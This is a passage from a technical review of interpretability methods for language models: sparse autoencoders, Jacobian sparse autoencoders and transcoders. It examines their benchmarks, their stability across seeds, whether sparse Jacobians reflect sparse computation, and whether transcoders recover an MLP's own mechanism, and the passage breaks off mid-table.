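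Ablation removes something that was present on a token, so if this has an effect, the model was relying on it. Steering instead adds a decoder vector, often at a strength that never occurs naturally. If this has an effect, later layers respond to the direction, but the model may rarely produce it by itself.

Both need a control, since a large enough change in any direction will alter the output. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" experiment used randomly chosen latents as a control. Causal editing scores also need a baseline. A fully trained SAE scored 0.72, but SAEs with a random encoder or decoder scored 0.64 and 0.55, so only the difference can count as evidence of learned features.

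*SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark used for the probing and absorption scores in the earlier comparison with transcoders, combines several tests because any single measure can hide trade-offs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests, including two that use ablation, which means switching off chosen latents. One starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender latents are switched off. The other checks whether switching off the latents for one category harms that category's classifier more than it harms the other classifiers.

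SAEs scored lower on both tests as training went on, at least when 500 latents were switched off. With the standard setting of 10, scores on the bias test still fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either test. Both also measure an ablation's effect on a separate classifier rather than on the language model's own output, so they are less direct than they appear.

Probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable test, although it still did not reliably separate close variants of one design. Automated interpretability was also repeatable. On one SAE from *Gemma Scope*, a difference of more than about 0.016 between two average scores was unlikely to be noise. But a repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other tests against synthetic data with known features, but could not check automated interpretability this way because those features have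 no text to explain.

### Uses for an unstable dictionary

Many uses of an SAE don't require its latents to be unique. In the *Qwen-Scope* example, suppressing one latent removed unwanted Chinese text, and that fix is no worse even though another seed would have produced a different latent. Uniqueness is also unnecessary when researchers use latents to form a hypothesis and then test it on the model itself. In both cases the evidence comes from the intervention, and the SAE only helps researchers choose where to intervene.

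It is riskier to draw conclusions from what a dictionary lacks. If a third of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight others, one SAE can easily miss features that another would find. Failing to find a latent for deception therefore does little to show that a model will never lie, which is the kind of claim some researchers have hoped to establish by listing all of a model's features. Training several SAEs would find more features, but Paulo and Belrose found that the number of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added seeds.

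### What carries over to transcoders and JSAEs

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary SAEs. The table shows which tools the studies covered, including the earlier experiment on a small transformer with known features.

| Test | SAEs | Transcoders | JSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with random weights | Yes | No | Only for sparsity of the Jacobian |
| Random encoder or decoder | Yes | No | No |
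| Different seeds | Yes | Yes | No |
| 113 classification tasks | Yes | Compared with neurons only | No |
| Known features | Yes | Yes | No |

Korznikov and colleagues say they didn't test transcoders and don't assume the same gaps would appear. The results across seeds seem to carry over partly to transcoders, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder latents that recur are mostly copies of single neurons.

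Instability could be a bigger problem for JSAEs, because a link depends on two latents. If 42% of the latents on each side recurred in a second run, independently of one another, both latents would recur for only about 18% of possible pairs. JSAEs also use TopK, which was less stable than ReLU. The Jacobian penalty might make training more consistent by ruling out some of the alternatives, but that would need testing.

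The most informative missing control for transcoders is probably to train them on a model with random weights. The MLP's input still carries token identity in such a model, so the transcoders could well have readable latents there too. In Pythia-160M, transcoders score about ten points higher than SAEs. If the same lead appeared in a copy of Pythia-160M with random weights, it couldn't be evidence that transcoders are better at finding what the MLP has learned.

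## Whether a sparse Jacobian means sparse computation

A JSAE is supposed to show that each output feature of an MLP depends on only a few input features. Its loss penalises derivatives, though, and a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian is necessary but not sufficient for each output latent to depend on few input latents.

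In the toy MLP, where $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, a derivative can misstate the effect of a larger change in the input. At (1, 0.5), $y_1$ is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1. If the slope stayed constant, lowering $x_1$ by 1 would lower $y_1$ by 1, but $y_1$ falls by only 0.5 because it stops at zero. At (0, 0.5), the derivative is 0, yet raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $y_1$ from 0 to 0.5. This second kind of error matters more for a JSAE, because researchers take a near-zero Jacobian entry to mean that there is no link between the input and the output.

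### Tests with large changes

Farnik and colleagues therefore measured how output latents respond to large changes in input latents. On a given token, they varied one input latent from 0 to at least 5, twice the median strength of 2.5, while holding the others at their real values, and recorded the strength of one output latent.

Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is flat up to a threshold, then jumps and continues as a straight line. The last 2% fitted neither shape, though most were close to straight. A straight line has the same derivative everywhere, so a derivative of zero means that the input latent has no effect on the output latent anywhere in the range, as long as the other input latents don't change.

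JSAEs produced noticeably more straight lines than ordinary SAEs, so the training seems to make the derivative a better guide to the computation, even though the loss doesn't directly penalize curvature.

In another test, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent and compared the resulting change in an output latent with the corresponding Jacobian entry. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the two were almost equal in size for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, they were almost equal for 97.5% of 10,000 pairs. Another 2.1% formed a cluster where the entry was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, and the remaining 0.4% were scattered outliers.

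The pairs in the cluster typically had JumpReLU-like curves, with the input latent's actual strength just above the jump. The curve is nearly flat there, so the derivative is close to zero, but subtracting 1 from the input latent takes it below the jump and switches the output latent off.

Some of these jumps may come from the output SAE rather than the MLP. Suppose an output latent has strength 2 and is the weakest of the 32 that TopK keeps. If the change to the input raises another latent from just below 2 to just above it, TopK drops the first latent and its strength goes from 2 to 0, even though the MLP's output has barely changed.

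Whatever their cause, these are the failures that the objection predicts. Each token has 1,024 pairs of active latents, so a rate of 2.1% would mean about 20 hidden effects per token. That would be negligible compared with 900 visible links per token, but not if a JSAE had reduced them to 50.

The 97.7% figure is also weaker evidence about strong links than it seems. For half of the pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the average size of the entry was below 0.0007. For these pairs, a match usually means that the derivative predicted almost no change and almost nothing changed. This is good evidence that most of the links that appear to be missing are in fact missing. A separate figure for the largest entries is needed to show how well the derivative predicts the effects of the links a researcher would want to read.

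### Interactions and newly active latents

Both tests change one input latent at a time. At (1, 1) in the toy MLP, $y_1$ is 1. If $x_2$ stays at 1, then $y_1 = x_1$ for every $x_1$ from 0 upwards, which is a straight line. Likewise, $y_1 = x_2$ if $x_1$ stays at 1. Subtracting 1 from either input lowers $y_1$ by 1, as the derivatives predict. The layer passes all these tests, but a layer that computed the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ would also pass them, because it would have the same curves and derivatives.

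The difference appears only when both inputs change. Based on the derivatives, removing both should lower $y_1$ by 2, but it falls by 1. Someone running the published linearity tests on an AND could therefore conclude that it was a sum.

This matters because explanations of a network usually involve several latents at once. A researcher who claims that three input latents account for an output latent is also claiming that the other 29 could be removed together without much effect. Adding up the results of 29 separate tests doesn't establish this. The problem would be worse in gated MLPs, because a product $a \times b$ is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, yet neither factor has an effect when the other is zero.

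The tests also cover only pairs of latents that were already active, so they leave out cases like (0, 0.5) in the toy MLP, where a large change switches an output on. Such cases can't be rare, because the output SAE always keeps exactly $k$ latents. Whenever a change to the input turns one of them off, it must turn on another, which the tests didn't cover.

A more demanding test would delete all of a JSAE's weak links at once, much as the ablation in *Interactions between crosscoder features* did with all the smaller contributions to the neurons.

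### Fewer links or smaller ones

Training can reduce the Jacobian penalty by concentrating the effect in fewer entries or by shrinking all the entries. Only the first makes the MLP easier to understand, but both can reduce the number of entries above a threshold such as 0.01, so that count can't be used to distinguish them.

To separate them, Farnik and colleagues treated the whole Jacobian as one long list of numbers and computed its $L_p$ norms:

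$$\|J\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of absolute values. As $p$ grows, the largest entries dominate, and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. If every entry shrinks by half, so does every norm. If only the small entries shrink, $L_1$ falls a lot while $L_4$ and $L_\infty$ hardly change.

The table works through an invented example with 1,024 entries, of which 10 are 0.3 and the rest are 0.015.

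| Matrix | Entries above 0.01 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Every entry halved | 10 | 9.1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Only the small entries reduced, to 0.0015 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The count above 0.01 is the same in the last two rows, although halving a matrix does nothing to make it sparser.

Averaging over a million tokens in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, Farnik and colleagues found a pattern much closer to the last row. The Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change came from small entries shrinking relative to large ones. This answers the objection, but only for one layer of their smallest model. The slight overall shrinkage is also consistent with the earlier suggestion that training weakens the links partly by shortening the output SAE's encoder vectors.

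In *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post announcing the method, Farnik accepts that shrinkage distorts the threshold count. She suggests dividing the Jacobian by a norm that depends mainly on its largest entries before counting, but says that this has its own problems and leaves open what a proper measure would be. One possible problem is that a single unusually large entry would make all the others look negligible.

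She also reports trying about a dozen other penalties. One of them, SCAD, gave a slightly better trade-off than $L_1$, but the team kept $L_1$ for simplicity. SCAD treats small entries much as $L_1$ does but levels off for large ones, so it doesn't push strong links to shrink.

### Trained and random models

Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs and JSAEs on transformers with randomly reinitialised weights. Heap and colleagues had found that automated interpretability scores could be about as high for random models as for trained ones, which raised the question of whether sparse Jacobians are just as easy to obtain with random weights.

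In layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the trained model had a clearly sparser Jacobian than a randomly initialized one, with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs. Using JSAEs also increased sparsity by a much larger relative amount in the trained model. Farnik and colleagues conclude that sparse computation is at least partly learned.

One reader of the post asked whether the JSAE method makes the language model's computation sparse, or only that of the autoencoders. The method does leave the model unchanged. Farnik claims that the MLP can be described in a way that makes its connections sparse, and she presents the method as a test of whether such a description can be found. If one were just as easy to find for a random network, the result would reflect the flexibility of large dictionaries rather than what the model has learned.

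But the comparison uses the threshold count, so the question of scale comes back. Another reader gave the example of an MLP that does nothing during training except get smaller, so that

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{trained}}(x) = c \cdot \text{MLP}_{\text{random}}(x)$$

for some small $c$. Every Jacobian entry would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, though the layer would be computing the same thing. This reader proposed measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ norm to the $L_2$ norm.

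A real trained MLP might instead have larger outputs than a random one, and then the count would understate the difference. Scale also affects training. If an MLP's outputs and the output latents both doubled, the squared reconstruction error would quadruple but the Jacobian penalty would only double. The same $\lambda$ would then give the penalty half as much weight relative to the reconstruction error. A fair comparison should therefore include the $L_p$ norms for both models and try several values of $\lambda$ on each.

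The same reader pointed out that even a ratio of norms depends on how the latents are scaled. Suppose we stretch the model's activations along the direction of one output feature and retrain the SAEs. The corresponding output latent and all of its Jacobian entries get larger, but the entries for the other output latents stay the same. This changes the ratio without changing the features or their dependencies. The size of an entry depends on the units used for its two latents, and there is no obvious natural choice of units.

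Farnik agreed with much of this and with the request for more data. She thought the $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ norm would be better for rescaling than $L_2$, which depends too much on the many small entries. She said she didn't regard the random-model result as central to the paper, though it appears in the abstract as support for the claim that models learn sparse computation. That claim is plausible, but the published comparison can't yet rule out an effect of scale.

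### Cutting links and measuring the damage

The measures so far all describe the Jacobian itself. Fillingham and colleagues' benchmark SCALAR, from November 2025, instead tests how many links the model can do without. Given a pair of SAEs, it works as follows:

1. Estimate how strongly each input latent affects each output latent, and rank all the links.
2. Keep the $n$ strongest links. For each output latent, set to zero every input latent that has no remaining link to it, run the layer, and record only that output latent.
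3. Replace the layer's output with the reconstruction from these output latents, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the original model.
4. Repeat for 35 values of $n$, from a single link to all of them, and compute the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$.

A low score is good, because it means that the model still predicts well when many links are gone.

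The ranking uses integrated gradients in place of a single derivative. If $z$ is the list of input latents on a token and $f_i(z)$ is the strength of output latent $i$, the contribution of input latent $j$ is

$$a_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}(t z)\, dt$$

Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the real input, then multiplies it by the input. In the toy MLP at (1, 0.5), the points on the line are $(t, 0.5t)$. The first neuron is off until $t = 2/3$, so the derivative with respect to each input is 1 for only the last third of the line. The contributions are $1 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.33$ for $x_1$ and $0.5 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.17$ for $x_2$, which add up to the actual output of 0.5. Multiplying each input by its derivative at the endpoint would give 1 and 0.5, which add up to three times the actual output.

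Fillingham and colleagues approximated the integral with five points, computed it for 576 activation samples and ranked the links by its root mean square. The ranking therefore accounts for large changes. Cutting many links together also tests the interactions that Farnik and colleagues' experiments left out.

They applied this to their toy transformer, which has four layers and predicts characters in Shakespeare. Each SAE had 512 latents, so a pair had 262,144 possible links. For each layer, they tried 12 non-zero values of $\lambda$ and kept the one with the best SCALAR score. This selection should favour the JSAEs.

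| Layer | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | +602% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | −25% |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | −10% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | +14% |

JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the outer two. Both scores in layer 0 are tiny, though the increase there looks large.

Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but this figure seems to come from an arithmetic slip. They print the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000, and the improvement is exactly 8.54% if one adds the printed numbers without their units. With the units included, the total falls from about 348,000 to 345,000, an improvement of roughly 1%. This is well within the margin of error, so the two methods are tied on this benchmark.

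### Staircase SAEs

The same paper introduces Staircase SAEs, which encourage sparse links without adding a penalty on links. The SAEs at successive depths share one large dictionary. The first can use only the first block of latents, the second can use the first two, and so on. Each SAE has its own biases, so it can switch off unneeded latents from earlier blocks.

The idea is that many features pass through a layer unchanged on the residual stream. Two independently trained SAEs may divide such a feature differently, which creates several links where there should be one. If the second SAE can reuse the first one's latent, a single link is enough. In practice, between 55% and 75% of the active latents at a given depth came from earlier blocks.

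The paper's 59.67% improvement for Staircase SAEs isn't comparable with the 8.54% for JSAEs. Fillingham and colleagues measured JSAEs across the MLP alone, but they measured Staircase SAEs across the MLP block, which includes the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP. The shared latents help most on that path.

The 59.67% is also a *relative* score, which divides the area by the number of possible links. A Staircase pair around an MLP block has twice as many possible links as a TopK pair, so it would show a 50% improvement even if both had the same area. The same unit error also affects this total. Correcting it reduces the relative improvement to about 52% and the absolute improvement from the reported 19% to about 3%, so nearly all of the relative gain comes from dividing by the number of possible links.

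Fillingham and colleagues warn that unused latents can inflate the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. They consider the relative score fairer for Staircase SAEs. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Staircase SAEs were 39% better on the relative score and 23% worse on the absolute score. In a blind comparison of 1,000 latents from each method on that model, human judges had no clear preference, so sharing latents doesn't appear to make them harder to understand.

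Staircase SAEs can also span whole transformer blocks, where attention makes JSAEs impractical. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that a full Jacobian for attention in GPT-2 small would take 2.25 terabytes on one passage of 1,024 tokens. That size makes training a JSAE across a block impractical, but it doesn't show that a trained one would fail to find sparse links.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

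Farnik and colleagues found that JSAEs made the Jacobian much sparser, but SCALAR found almost no overall benefit from them. Both results can be right, because SCALAR compares the reduced circuit with the original model, so its score also includes reconstruction errors. A pair of SAEs that reconstructs badly scores poorly even with every link in place.

Fillingham and colleagues also computed a version that compares the reduced circuit with the full pair of SAEs, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstruction. The table shows both versions for some of their values of $\lambda$, as changes relative to ordinary TopK SAEs.

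| Layer | $\lambda$ | Change in score, links only | Change in score, links and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | −48% | −25% |
| 1 | 0.0027 | −81% | +15% |
| 2 | 0.0033 | −31% | −10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | −91% | +157% |
| 3 | 0.0022 | +74% | +14% |

In layers 1 and 2, the penalty worked as intended. Removing many of the SAE pair's links had far less effect, and this outweighed the worse reconstruction at moderate values of $\lambda$ but not at higher ones. Layer 0 followed a similar pattern at the largest values of $\lambda$, but in layer 3 no value helped on either version. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best $\lambda$ for some layers, or that some layers are harder to describe sparsely.

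A pair of SAEs whose output never changed would get a perfect score on the links-only version, so part of the 91% improvement may reflect an output SAE whose output no longer changes much.

SCALAR also gives little weight to small numbers of links, which matter most to a human reader. The area is computed from 1 to 262,144 links on a linear scale, and only 0.4% of that range lies below 1,000 links. If a JSAE explained a layer well with 500 links and an ordinary pair needed 5,000, the JSAE's links would be much easier to read, but the score would barely change. A logarithmic scale, or a report of how many links it takes to reach a given KL divergence, would bring the benchmark closer to testing what JSAEs are meant to achieve.

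The models are also very different. A character-level model with 216,000 parameters may have less sparse structure to find than Pythia-410M, and nobody has published SCALAR scores for JSAEs on a larger model. The evidence so far supports the claim that JSAEs can concentrate an MLP's links in some layers, but it doesn't show that they usually do so without losing too much accuracy.

### Comparing JSAEs with transcoders

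All of these tests compare JSAEs with other pairs of SAEs. Farnik and colleagues see no meaningful way yet to compare JSAEs with transcoders quantitatively. They think this would first need much more general methods for scoring explanations of MLP circuits.

Balagansky, a researcher who replied to the post, disagreed. He thought both methods address the same problem, finding interpretable circuits, and he wanted to see how the circuits they find differ. He also suggested a simple baseline from his own work, which matches each output feature with the most similar input feature without using gradients. JSAEs should have to beat this baseline. In four of the five pairs that Farnik and colleagues published, the two latents seemed to respond to the same thing, so matching by similarity might also have found some of those links.

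Farnik and colleagues are right that the existing scores can't be used to compare Jacobian sparse autoencoders with transcoders. Fuzzing doesn't test links, and counting Jacobian entries makes no sense for a transcoder's latents. But one can use both kinds of model to predict how an MLP's output will change when its input changes, and check those predictions against the real MLP.

It's even possible to put the two in the same form. Take a pair of SAEs, with decoder vectors $d_j$ on the input side and encoder vectors $e_i$ on the output side. The JSAE's link from latent $j$ to latent $i$ is $e_i \cdot J(\hat{x})\, d_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the real MLP. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder gives

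$$\sum_{t \in S} (e_i \cdot d^{\text{TC}}_t)\,(e^{\text{TC}}_t \cdot d_j)$$

where $S$ is the set of transcoder latents active on the token, and $e^{\text{TC}}_t$ and $d^{\text{TC}}_t$ are their encoder and decoder vectors. Each term is a route from input latent $j$ through transcoder latent $t$ to output latent $i$. The transcoder thus gives its own answer to the question of which input features affect which output features.

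A head-to-head test could then run as follows:

1. Pick a real token and change several of its input latents together, for instance by replacing those for a Polish surname with those for an English one.
2. Run the real MLP before and after, and record the change in its output, $\Delta y$.
3. Let each tool predict this change using only its $m$ strongest links, and call the prediction $\Delta\hat{y}$.
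4. Compute the error $\|\Delta y - \Delta\hat{y}\|^2 / \|\Delta y\|^2$, average it over many tokens and plot it against $m$.

Very small changes give the JSAE an unfair advantage, because its links come from the real MLP's derivatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's directly, but a JSAE would pass that test automatically. Large changes to several latents are more informative, because derivatives can be inaccurate for large changes, while a transcoder can recalculate which of its latents are active. The test should also use an ordinary pair of SAEs, because a JSAE's SAEs were trained to make the MLP's own links sparse.

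The same test could include the MLP's own neurons, since each is also a route from input to output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that every new dictionary method should be compared with neurons, because recent work on circuits has rarely made this comparison and nobody knows how much the dictionaries add. If the 50 most important neurons predicted $\Delta y$ as well as 50 links from a JSAE, the JSAE would be worth using only if it were easier to interpret.

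An explanation can predict the output well without being understandable, so readability would need a second measurement. The test of link explanations suggested earlier could be extended to descriptions of the $m$ transcoder latents. The extended test would be close to the general scoring method that Farnik and colleagues say is missing, but it needs only one well-defined task.

No comparison of JSAEs with transcoders appears to have been published as of October 2026. Fillingham and colleagues chose to study SAEs instead of transcoders, arguing that SAEs show all the information present at a given depth, so any interaction between two SAEs must pass through the part of the model between them. Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on their small model with known neurons, but didn't include JSAEs. That model would be a good place to start, since each MLP's output is a sum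 of at most eight known vectors. One could check whether a JSAE's output latents match those vectors and whether its links lead back to the input directions that each neuron reads.

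## Whether transcoders recover the MLP's own mechanism

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP's outputs on ordinary text, regardless of how it computes them. If it computes them differently from the MLP, a circuit traced through its latents describes the transcoder's mechanism instead of the model's.

### The right output by another route

The toy MLP computes $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal on every training token, as with two features that always occur together. A transcoder with these two latents then fits the data perfectly:

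$$\hat{y}_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

The transcoder has zero FVU and does not increase the loss. But its first latent ignores $x_2$, so a researcher would conclude that $x_2$ has no effect on $y_1$. At (1, 0), however, the MLP gives $y_1 = 0$ and the transcoder gives $y_1 = 1$.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an Anthropic note, Olah (2025) describes whether transcoders recover the MLP's own mechanism as a problem of mechanistic faithfulness. He compares it to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list through different steps. He illustrates the problem with a toy model and suggests that "Jacobian matching" might help.

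Jacobian matching means training the transcoder to have the same derivatives as the MLP as well as the same outputs. A derivative shows what would happen if $x_2$ changed by itself, even if that never happens in the training data. At (1, 1), the two Jacobians in the example are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

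To compare them, treat each matrix as a list of four numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.77$$

A latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ would bring this to 1. A training term that penalises the difference between the matrices would therefore favour the correct latent, even though both latents fit the outputs equally well.

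The comparison reveals the error only on tokens where the latent is active. At (0.3, 0.3), the first row of each Jacobian is zero and the cosine is 1. A real transcoder also can't match the MLP's Jacobian exactly, because with $k$ active latents its own Jacobian has rank at most $k$.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence that a network can imitate most of an MLP's behaviour without copying its neurons. They trained new gated MLPs to reproduce one 10,240-neuron MLP in Gemma 3 4B. A new MLP of the same width left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and 73% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it. One with 1,280 neurons left 15% unexplained, but under 1% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it, although it had room for up to 12.5%.

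Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose one MLP computes $a$ from the input and the next computes $b$ from $a$. A latent in the first layer can write both $a$ and $b$, so that $b$ appears to come directly from the input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour.

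### Latents that copy neurons

If transcoders recover the MLP's mechanism, some of their latents should correspond to parts of that mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such latents in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models all have gated MLPs, whose neurons each read the input along two vectors, so they first needed a single direction to compare with a latent's encoder vector.

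Neuron $j$ has the activation $\varphi(g)\,u$, where $g = w_j \cdot x$ is its gate reading and $u = p_j \cdot x$ is the other reading. When $g$ is large, $\varphi(g)$ is close to $g$, and the activation changes fastest along

$$u\,w_j + g\,p_j$$

Strong activations nearly always have a positive $g$. When $u$ is similar in size to $g$, this direction is close to $p_j + w_j$ if $u$ is positive and to $p_j - w_j$ if $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. One reads $p_j + w_j$ and writes $v_j$, the neuron's output vector, and the other reads $p_j - w_j$ and writes $-v_j$.

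A latent is neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same unit, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. This is very unlikely by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 units in each layer and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, so the best match for a random direction would be below 0.1.

The table gives neuron-aligned latents as a percentage of the dictionary and of all latent activations. The figures for the 0.6 threshold come from one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. Those for 0.7 are averages over the second half of the layers.

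| Model | Dictionary, 0.6 | Activations, 0.6 | Dictionary, 0.7 | Activations, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 3.6 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 7.2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 10.7 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 47.1 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 34 |

Neuron-aligned latents are usually a small part of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as the others. The paper's abstract fairly describes them as "a substantial fraction" of active latents in late layers, but their exact share depends heavily on the threshold. Across all the transcoders, it ranges from 38% to 83% on the first measure and from 14% to 59% on the second, where it exceeds half for seven of the 13.

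The share is usually lower in early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it is 22% in the first half of the model and 55% in the second. But it is 46% in the first half of Qwen3 14B, and two of the 13 transcoders have a larger share in early layers than in late ones.

Matching weights would mean little if the latent and the neuron were active on different tokens, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's activation predicts when a matching latent is active. They used latents in Gemma 3 4B whose decoder vectors closely matched a neuron's, and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a token where the latent is active ranks above one where it isn't (0.5 for guessing). When the encoder vectors also matched closely, with a cosine above 0.85, the median AUC was about 0.998. It was only 0.61 for encoder cosines between 0.3 and 0.5, so a close decoder match alone doesn't show that the latent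 and the neuron are active on the same tokens.

Neuron-aligned latents are more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, such a latent is typically active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the layer's 32 strongest.

These latents also make up much of the circuits that researchers trace. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the latents in attribution graphs for every transcoder tested except one, where the share was about 38%. In Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed between 56% and 61% whether the graph kept 10 or 100 latents per token, so they weren't concentrated among the unimportant latents.

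### Where the Jacobian alignment comes from

To find out which latents behave as the MLP does, Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the cosine from the toy example to real tokens. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix $d_i e_i^\top$ for each active latent, so they could also compute the cosine for a group of latents or for a single one. For one latent it is

$$\frac{d_i \cdot J_{\text{MLP}}\,e_i}{\|d_i\|\,\|e_i\|\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|}$$

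where $\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This measures how far the MLP's output moves along the latent's decoder vector when its input moves along the encoder vector. In the toy example at (1, 1), the latent that ignores $x_2$ scores 0.58 and the correct one scores 0.82. Even the correct latent falls short of 1 because the MLP's Jacobian includes the copying neuron as well.

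At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone scored about the same, and the other latents scored about 0.05. Results were similar in six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, although the other latents scored closer to 0.1 overall and higher in the last few layers.

The transcoder's low score is only partly due to its having just a few dozen active latents. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the same number of the MLP's own neurons, the score was 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. The neurons do have an advantage, since the MLP's Jacobian is exactly the sum of their contributions.

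This test concerns only very small changes, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge. A JumpReLU latent's output jumps when the latent crosses its threshold, and the derivative leaves out the jump. A latent could therefore mispredict the effect of small changes and still correctly predict the effect of replacing an English surname with a Polish one. The test proposed earlier to compare JSAEs with transcoders would cover larger changes like this.

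### Different seeds and starting points

SAEs trained with different random seeds share only some of their latents. To see whether transcoders share more, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with $k = 64$ on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent with similar encoder and decoder vectors (cosines above 0.7).

| Dictionary size | Recurring latents | Neuron-aligned latents | Both |
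|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the recurring latents were neuron-aligned. A dictionary about 30 times as large had only about twice as many recurring latents, or 22,000, which is close to the 20,480 units the layer's neurons provide. A very large dictionary of this kind therefore offers little extra benefit to a researcher who wants latents that another training run would also find.

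The abstract goes further and claims that *only* neuron-aligned latents correspond stably to something in the MLP, but the paper's results for JumpReLU transcoders don't support this. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 80% of the recurring latents were not neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents, which matter because Gemma Scope 2 and other widely used collections use JumpReLU.

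Some of the instability in the TopK transcoders may come from incomplete training. The encoder vectors of their neuron-aligned latents had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, but those of the other latents stayed much closer, with a median cosine of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were ever active had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. The TopK transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with the 10 billion that Quirke and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Longer training makes SAEs more consistent across seeds, and it might do the same for these transcoders.

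The encoder's initialization also affects how many latents match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder vector near a neuron's reading direction. After training, 92% of the encoder vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% in a transcoder initialized at random. Training also converged faster to the same loss and left fewer dead latents. This suggests that neurons are a good starting point, but also that reconstruction alone doesn't determine the encoder vectors. If two very different sets of encoder vectors fit about equally well, a good fit can't show that either set is the one the model uses.

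### Addition and counting characters

Two behaviours that other researchers had already studied provide a more concrete test. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. These neurons write to a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and setting them to zero reduces accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

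Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write into the same 16 dimensions. In a published transcoder with 131,072 latents, they found 87. Of these, 63 had a decoder vector close to that of one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the output of the real MLP:

| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
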